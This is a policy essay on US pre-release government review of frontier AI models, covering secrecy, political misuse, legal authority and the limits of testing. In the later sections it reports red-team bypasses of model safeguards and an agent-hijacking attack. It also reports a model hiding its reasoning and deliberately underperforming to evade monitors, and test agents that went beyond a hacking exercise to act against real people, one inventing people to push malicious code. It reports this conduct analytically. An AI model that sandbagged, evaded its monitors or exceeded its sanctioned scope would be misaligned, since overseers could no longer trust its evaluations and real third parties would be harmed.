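Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed a way to judge the framework just after officials had finished it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release. She asks whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer the following:

- What makes a model covered? She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the standard of proof, so that a developer can predict the answer before it finishes training.
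- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to a restriction under that power, with written reasons.
- Who decides which organizations get early access, and by what criteria? About 100 had access when she wrote, and no criteria were public.
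- What can a developer do if it thinks the decision is wrong? She wants a written explanation, a stated way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.
- What will the public learn, and when? She asks for yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and a prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction.

Requiring written reasons would probably improve consistency the most. A reviewer who has to explain a decision can check it against earlier ones, and a developer can point out that a rival with a similar model got a different answer. Yearly totals would help less, because they could stay stable even if individual decisions varied widely.

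Her time limit would treat developers alike, but like the 30-day window in the executive order, it could allow a model to be released before reviewers had finished testing it. The limit would work better if reviewers had enough staff to finish early.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep part of the standard secret. If it published the exact test, a company could train its model to score just below the threshold without making the model less dangerous. Foreign governments might also learn from a detailed threshold which attacks the NSA considers possible and which American systems it is worried about.

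Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of gaming among banks, which seemed to tidy up their accounts as a federal examination approached. The effect was limited, partly because the banks had little time between examinations. An AI developer could adjust a model much faster.

Simple public thresholds have also become less useful over time. Several laws and bills have based them on the computing power used in training. De Mooy cites 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 1047 and in a current bill in Congress, and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. A company can measure this in advance, but it can also stay below the threshold by splitting up the work or using more efficient methods. Further training that uses little computing power may then make the model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

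De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests classified. US export controls have worked this way for decades. They stated how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer had to be before the rules applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A threshold would be harder to state for hacking ability, which has no natural unit like the length of an encryption key. Officials could still describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. That would reveal little, since developers and Britain's AISI already publish results of this kind.

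Keeping the standard secret also works less well against the companies most able to exploit it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft of the framework, and the executive order lets a developer ask whether an unfinished model is covered. A company that asks often enough can work out roughly where the threshold lies. If the threshold could be anywhere on a 100-point scale, a company could narrow it to a range of about six points by asking about four versions of a model, choosing each version after seeing the last answer. A new developer with one model would learn almost nothing before it had to submit that model.

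### Did officials treat the 2026 models consistently?

GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 are the most similar pair, because officials compared both with Mythos. Officials were harsher with Fable 5, but it was already on sale with a reported flaw in its safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. OpenAI, by contrast, cooperated before GPT-5.6 launched. These differences could justify the harsher response, although a company's cooperation is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

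If Anthropic was right that some models already on sale could find the same software flaws, officials withdrew Fable 5 for an ability that they allowed in other models. Officials might reply that Fable 5 could do far more harm once someone got past its safeguards, and that the tasks in Amazon's report were only a sample. That would be a real difference in risk, but outsiders can't check whether it exists.

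The hardest case to explain is GPT-6 Astra, which the government is not known to have put on hold. Officials may have changed their standard over the summer, been satisfied with the safety tests OpenAI added, or never reviewed the model. Only some of these would mean the government was inconsistent.

So the 2026 cases are good evidence that developers could not predict what the government would do, but much weaker evidence that it treated similar models differently. Better evidence could come from Britain, where AISI has tested many of the same models as the American agencies, much as the EMA reviews many of the same drugs as the FDA. Researchers could compare the drug decisions because both agencies had published their reasons, but the American AI testers have published almost nothing since June.

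## Could approval become a political weapon?

An official who can stop a release can also demand something unrelated to safety in return for allowing it. He could ask a developer to change how its model answers questions about the president, or to drop a lawsuit against the government. He could also approve a friendly company's model with little review. That company would have no reason to complain, so outsiders would probably hear about punishments more often than favors.

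Officials can pressure a company by threatening to refuse approval, even if everyone knows the refusal would be illegal. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and a court would take 60 days to overturn the refusal. A company certain to win would still lose $300 million by fighting, so it would do better to accept any demand that cost less. If the court took ten days, the officials could extract at most $50 million.

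Critics on the right and the left both make this argument. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), a May commentary for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that the conditions for approval would grow. An administration might start by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later one might ask why a model's output conflicts with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a registry of algorithms became a licensing system that also governs what models may output. Chinese regulators don't face independent courts, however, so the comparison shows that approval could expand this way but is weaker evidence that it would in the United States.

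In August the Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The think tank concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, but it objects to a president doing so alone and in secret.

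Some supporters of approval also worry that it could be used as a political weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

### Two directors and a halt to publishing

Accounts differ on how the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as head of its testing center in April 2026. Axios repeated reports that the administration had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had picked his successor, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding.

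Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the department in August that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) offers no direct evidence of the motive. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so either someone else objected to his background or there was another reason.

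Fall resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Khanna's letter cites reporting that the White House had forced him out too. The two departures weakened the center, but they are poor evidence of what the White House wanted from it.

Administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a June 9 Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, questioned the move that month, and his *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

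Despite the halt, the center and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking operations. By November, though, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. Officials had finished the framework by August, so it is harder to explain this as a normal pause while they wrote new rules.

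The motive for the halt is still unclear. Khanna complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. Hiding those findings would not obviously benefit American companies or the president's allies. Excessive caution or disorder could explain the halt just as well as politics.

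### The secret framework

The government showed its August framework to selected companies but not to the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" on X, according to Fortune. In September more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, which usually disagree about regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

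Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued them on September 1. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that this administration has used regulation to make companies compete for its favor and has retaliated against AI companies before.

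The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

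The refusal came with an index of the records the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The index therefore officially confirms press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the government was deciding which organizations could use new models first.

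The government says it derived the partner lists from confidential lists of the companies' customers. That fits with OpenAI's practice of sending names to officials for comment. If the companies propose the names, officials who wanted to do a political favor or punish someone would be more likely to remove a name than to add one. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have removed any.

To withhold the framework, the government relies partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified information. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the June executive order classifies only the tests that decide which models are covered. In August, a White House official also suggested that the framework was unclassified, while telling Axios that the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone. The official may have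 been wrong, or the government may have classified the text later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

The Associated Press's November story about the center's officials reporting informally to the White House relied on two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement is worrying because it leaves fewer records. If a White House aide phoned a tester and asked them to soften a finding, the finished report might show no sign of it. But nobody has produced an example of this.

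### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that threatened the company's business with the military and military contractors. The administration also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The company sued, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for speaking about AI safety (Özden, 2026, *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*).

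A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction, according to the civil liberties group EFF. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* says the judge found the sanctions were probably illegal retaliation. The injunction is temporary, and in June Anthropic was still seeking a final verdict. EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in a joint *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

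This is good evidence that the administration was willing to punish an AI company for its public stance, but weaker evidence that the Commerce Department did so when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did celebrate the order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security observed that the government had invited speculation about its motives by not explaining why it singled out Anthropic.

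But Hegseth did not issue the order, and Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to the Pentagon's quarrel. Two weeks later they also held back GPT-5.6, whose developer was on better terms with the administration. Some senior officials were trying to mend relations with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen contact with the company because she took the Treasury's worries about Mythos seriously. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or a disproportionate response to one. A desire to retaliate may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused the order.

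### The administration's replies

The White House says that companies take part voluntarily. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," PBS reported. That is a good answer to the claim that the order itself creates a license, but a weaker answer to the fear of political pressure, because the events of June gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. Voluntary arrangements can even make abuse easier to hide, because pressure applied in a phone call may leave no record, while a formal refusal produces a document that a company can take to court.

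Officials also have reasons for secrecy. If they published a list of trusted partners, attackers would learn which banks and power companies had access to powerful hacking tools. Customer lists are commercially sensitive too. These reasons justify withholding the names and the test questions much more than they justify withholding the rules for choosing partners or the length of a review.

Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the center is tiny and a developer might take its warnings more seriously if the White House stood behind them. There is also a democratic case for the move, because voters can remove a president but not a tester. But the White House could support the center's budget and still let it publish its findings.

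### How politicians overruled the FDA on Plan B

Plan B, an emergency contraceptive meant for use within three days of sex, is a well-documented case of political interference in drug approval under presidents of both parties. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. Health groups petitioned the agency in 2001 to allow sales without a prescription, and the manufacturer applied for the same change in 2003. That December the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor, and the agency's reviewers agreed. In May 2004 the acting head of its drug center refused the change, saying there was too little data on girls under 16.

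GAO investigated the FDA's Plan B decision and in 2005 called the process unusual. The directors who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign. Between 1994 and 2004, Plan B was the only drug the FDA refused to move to over-the-counter sale after its advisers had recommended the change. The agency was also under political pressure when it finally allowed sales to adults in August 2006, because two Democratic senators were blocking the confirmation of its commissioner until it made a decision.

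Women and advocacy groups sued the FDA in 2005, and the court let them question officials under oath. In March 2009 Judge Edward Korman found that political pressure had led the FDA to depart from its usual procedures. He ordered it to allow sales to 17-year-olds and to reconsider the age limit for everyone younger.

The second intervention was public. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to approve a one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, for all ages. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, announced that she agreed with her staff, but that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had directed her to refuse. Sebelius argued that the studies did not cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of them only 11. Her defenders could say that Congress had put her in charge of the FDA, and that an elected government should decide whether children can buy contraceptives.

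On April 5, 2013, Korman ruled that her decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." He ordered the FDA to remove the age and prescription limits within 30 days. The Obama administration appealed, then dropped the appeal in June, and the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for all ages on June 20.

People could see the interference because the advisers had voted in public, reviewers had put their conclusions in writing, and Hamburg had announced that she disagreed with her superior. Korman could reverse it because drug law set a standard. He could ask whether people could use the drug safely without a doctor, and whether the FDA had demanded the same data for other drugs. The people who sued were also independent of the manufacturer, which would need the FDA's goodwill for its next drug.

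Reviews of AI models have almost none of these protections. The reviewers don't publish their conclusions, and no statute defines how safe a model must be, so a judge asked to review a political decision about a model would have little to compare it with. Even with these protections, reversing the 2004 refusal took more than nine years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

Plan B has limits as a precedent. Politicians were responding to a moral dispute about teenagers and sex, and there is no sign that they wanted to punish the manufacturer or extract something from it. Hamburg's announcement also drew attention partly because no health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug before. Over decades, the agency made most of its decisions without such interference.

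### Does approval need an act of Congress?

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and presidents cannot create new ones on their own. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. A rule forbidding an American company to offer a model to Americans without government permission would almost certainly need a new law.

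Protect Democracy argues that the administration has acted without any apparent statutory authority. When the group asked for records of the legal basis, the government identified a draft executive order from May that included discussion with Justice Department lawyers, but withheld it. An executive order can direct agencies to use the powers they already have, but it can't give them new ones.

Existing law already lets the government test a model with the developer's consent. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden also used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, but he did not claim the power to refuse a release.

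Export law goes further, and Rozenshtein considers it a plausible, though strained, basis for the June order. A model's weights clearly count as technology that the government can control. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count too, if they contain the information needed to build a hacking tool. Harvard Law Review replies that Commerce's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

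The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is another possible legal basis, but it bars controls on "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not allow the president to impose tariffs, so judges may well be skeptical of another broad reading.

Even a broad reading of export law covers only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked citizenship could, in principle, have kept serving Americans, and the Commerce Department would have needed a different law to stop it.

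### Would approval be a prior restraint?

American courts almost always reject prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it takes place. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would harm national security. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A model that can explain how to attack a power grid resembles the bomb article more than the Pentagon Papers.

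The first dispute is whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any new decision. Tech Policy Press, however, concludes that the debates after lawsuits like this one settled that the government can control the export of code.

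Later courts have tended to separate what code expresses from what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still allowed a ban on distributing it. It is uncertain whether courts will treat AI models as speech at all. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

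Whether a court would accept a review probably depends on whether the reviewers examine what the model does or what it expresses. A court could well accept a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. A demand that the model change its answers about the president or climate change would be very hard to defend. The Center for American Progress fears that officials would make such demands in secret. It cites an earlier executive order against "woke AI" as a sign of the administration's interest in the content of models' answers.

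Özden suggests that a developer also has its own right not to create a product whose message it rejects. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. That argument would apply better to an order to retrain a model than to an order to delay its release.

Even if models are speech, the Constitution may allow a carefully limited approval step. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said a state could review films before release only if the censor decided quickly. To ban a film, the censor had to go to court and prove his case, and the court had to rule promptly. The June 2026 executive order limits the government's early access to 30 days, but it doesn't require officials to go to court to stop a release. The White House would answer that the order doesn't need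 to, because taking part is voluntary.

### What could a refused company do?

With an ordinary licensing law, a company could challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or if it exceeds the agency's powers. The judge would check whether the agency had considered the evidence, explained itself and treated similar cases alike, but would not retest the model. Anthropic used the same standard to challenge the Pentagon in a Washington appeals court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

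Export controls are different because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, to protect foreign policy from litigation. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the law. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government's national security claims, especially when the evidence is classified.

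A company that gives in to an informal request is in an even weaker position, because it has no order to challenge. It could rely on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress speech. But it would have to prove that the threat was real and that officials wanted to suppress speech rather than a dangerous ability. OpenAI could hardly have proved a threat while publicly describing its cooperation over GPT-5.6 as voluntary.

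Customers may be freer to sue than developers are. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, argued that the June order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest," as quoted by War on the Rocks. A week after Legion sued, Commerce lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. Courts can continue to hear a case after the government withdraws an order if it is likely to repeat what it did, but an agency that withdraws each order once the company agrees to its terms may never have to defend one in court.

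## Can a test before release support a yes or a no?

Even an agency free of political pressure would need evidence to decide whether to approve a model. Drug reviewers use clinical trials, and aircraft certifiers use engineering analysis and flight tests. AI testers use simulated networks, sets of questions and their own attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether FDA-style approval could work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on good tests, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own.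 Carpenter and Ezell ask what has to be true for approval regulation to work, but take no position on whether it is good policy, even for drugs.

### What approval takes for granted

The regulator has to be able to say what the product is and who makes it. It needs tests that measure the risk and a way to know whether the company ran them. It also has to notice if someone develops or sells a product without permission.

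Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A company registers a new drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States, outside hospitals and scientists take part in the trials, and insurers usually won't pay for a drug that isn't on their lists. Reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage.

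| | Drug | Aircraft | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One molecule at a stated dose | One design, with changes subject to review | A model that its developer retrains, filters and connects to new tools |
| Use | A stated disease | Flight within set limits | Almost anything people do with text or software |
| Main test | Randomized trials | Calculation, ground tests and flight tests | Question sets, simulated attacks, attempts to break safeguards |
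| Learning from failures | Reports of side effects, follow-up trials | Public accident investigations | Mostly companies' own disclosures |

In a randomized drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. The patients also resemble the people who will take it later. But testing a frontier model with typical users would not show whether it is safe to release, because thousands of harmless conversations reveal little about what one skilled attacker could do with it.

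Aircraft engineers can calculate the load that will break a wing, then check the answer by bending a real one, but nobody has a theory that predicts from an AI model's design what it will be able to do. Investigators also usually find out why an aircraft crashed, as they did with the 737 MAX.

Drug and aircraft regulators also approve products on incomplete evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification and Vioxx passed its trials, and both later proved unsafe. American doctors may also prescribe a drug for diseases the FDA never considered. But these regulators usually have a good idea of which harms to look for and how often each one occurs.

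### Where frontier models don't fit

Further training or a connection to new software tools can change how dangerous a model is. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. It also makes evidence harder to combine. If thousands of patients take the same drug, their reports of liver damage can be counted together. But two companies that build on the same AI model may run very different systems, so an accident at one may not be evidence about the other. Those companies may also lack the inside information needed to test the model properly themselves.

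Reviewers may not know which harms to test for, either. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers who try to provoke dangerous behavior have the same problem, since they mostly test for what people have already imagined.

Checking what companies do takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, while the Commerce Department's AI testing center could afford about 40 employees on its current budget. A developer could also train a model in secret or move abroad. Secret training is harder for the most advanced models, because it takes huge data centers whose owners might notice.

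Some of this has improved since 2024. Most frontier models still come from a few well-known companies, and testers can now measure hacking ability by whether a model breaks into a network. But models are also used in more varied ways, since many now work for hours with access to other software. Carpenter and Ezell thought the biggest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm. Most dangers other than hacking still lack such warning signs.

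They leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They expect regulators to learn what that step would need from lighter rules, such as registration, test reports and incident reporting. American drug law developed this way. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market but not block them in advance. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug worked came in 1962, after advances in statistics and clinical trials.

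The government is still building some of its AI tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the first test from the center's partnership with Scale, an AI data company, appeared in late October. The test is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the best objection to this patient approach. Drug regulators could learn from disasters because the country recovered from them, but the worst AI disaster might leave no chance to correct the rules. That is a reason to start early, but starting early doesn't improve the available tests, so an agency with an early veto would have to use it on weak evidence.

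### What government testers have found

Government testers have found serious problems that developers missed. In 2025, American and British officials tested the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways around them. A user could get a request past the filters entirely by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it. Another method worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of fixing the one flaw. The testers found some weaknesses before release and others afterward.

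OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other sites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. After more work, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

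If CAISI had needed to give a verdict after its initial analysis, it would have reported two harmless bugs. The team had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so even a careful review before launch might have missed what it found later.

Britain's AISI spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and work without the risk of a ban. Real attackers have neither advantage, so they would probably find the weaknesses harder to exploit than AISI did. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can be more valuable than a single test before release.

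These two accounts come from companies that want to look cooperative, though they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that its investigators covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and got a feasible plan for a physical attack from each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted, but common techniques got around them. The information was not new, so the models mainly saved time.

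### The Zero Energy test

AISI ran the most impressive test so far on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its defenses. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the research department's systems without human help.

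GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a UK cyber test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

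The conditions helped the models in several ways, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
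- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organizations.

AISI thought the models might also have done better with improved software tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding them. The test therefore doesn't show how often Astra could break into a real bank. But both models can find their own way through serious defenses, since they did so 23 times without a planted route. AISI said this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

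The timing is less encouraging for an approval agency. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November, before its launch, which would fit easily into a 30-day review. But the network took five months to design and build, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI published the result for GPT-6 Astra on December 1, almost three months after OpenAI released that model. An agency deciding on GPT-6 Astra in September would not have had this evidence.

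### The score depends on the test

GPT-6 Astra looks much less dangerous in some other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports results on challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite." It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so people's sense of difficulty is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

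High scores can mislead too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, with its 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, an agency that used only the old test would have overestimated the model's ability to handle unfamiliar software.

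A model can also change during a review. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same simulated network. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that gap could be luck. But the later version also succeeded against an industrial network where every earlier model had failed, which is better evidence that it had improved.

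A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which makes good behavior during a review weaker evidence of good behavior afterward. Testers try to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

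The situation was artificial, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Still, the result makes a low score harder to trust than a high one, because a model can hide an ability but can't break into a network without having the ability to do so.

### Safeguards keep changing

The Zero Energy results are for Astra without its safeguards, but the public gets the model with them, so an agency would have to test both. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure applies only to the tricks OpenAI tested, and attackers will look for others.

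The safeguards also differ between users, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. They change over time too. Fable 5 returned to the market in July with a different filter from the one it launched with, so the version an agency approved in June would no longer have been on sale a month later.

The agency could require a new review for every change, but that would delay fixes as well as harmful changes. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and waiting for approval would have left users exposed for longer. Drug regulators rarely have this problem because a company can't quickly fix a flaw in a drug's molecule.

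### Danger before release

A review before release also comes too late for some risks. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails its trials mostly sits on a shelf, where it harms nobody. But a company can keep using an AI model it never releases, and someone can steal it.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and some of their safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

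AISI found no evidence of real harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It had accidentally made some exercises harder, which led the agents to believe wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. It also couldn't tell to what extent the agents understood that the targets were real.

Both models in the July incident already had outside users, though not in the form that AISI tested. A similar incident can happen with a model nobody outside the company has used. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the break-ins OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 had different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their enclosure, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI reports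 that Irregular, a private company that evaluates its models, also gave models internet access by accident.

An approval step at launch would have prevented none of this. A longer review could even add to the risk if it meant more people ran a dangerous model without its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start earlier, for example before a large training run, but at that point there is no finished model to test. OpenAI says it now runs a safety evaluation that can block a model from internal use. That check is better timed than a review at launch, but the company is evaluating its own model.

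### Does it help to stop one model?

Refusing to approve one model may only delay the danger if developers elsewhere soon publish the weights of a similar one. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out in June 2026 and did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, according to The Decoder. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model about five months older. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

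If a four-month gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, anyone could download a comparable model by about January 2027, and a permanent refusal in September would have kept this ability from the public for only four months. But AISI warned that it could not predict from this comparison whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 70 tasks were also much narrower than an attack on a whole network, so the real gap for Astra could be much longer.

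Defenders can make good use of those months only if they know what is coming, and they can learn that from tests even if nobody can stop the model. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's cyber security center urged organizations to reassess their defenses. That warning will be just as useful when the same ability appears in a model from a developer that no American agency can block.

### Which verdicts can tests support?

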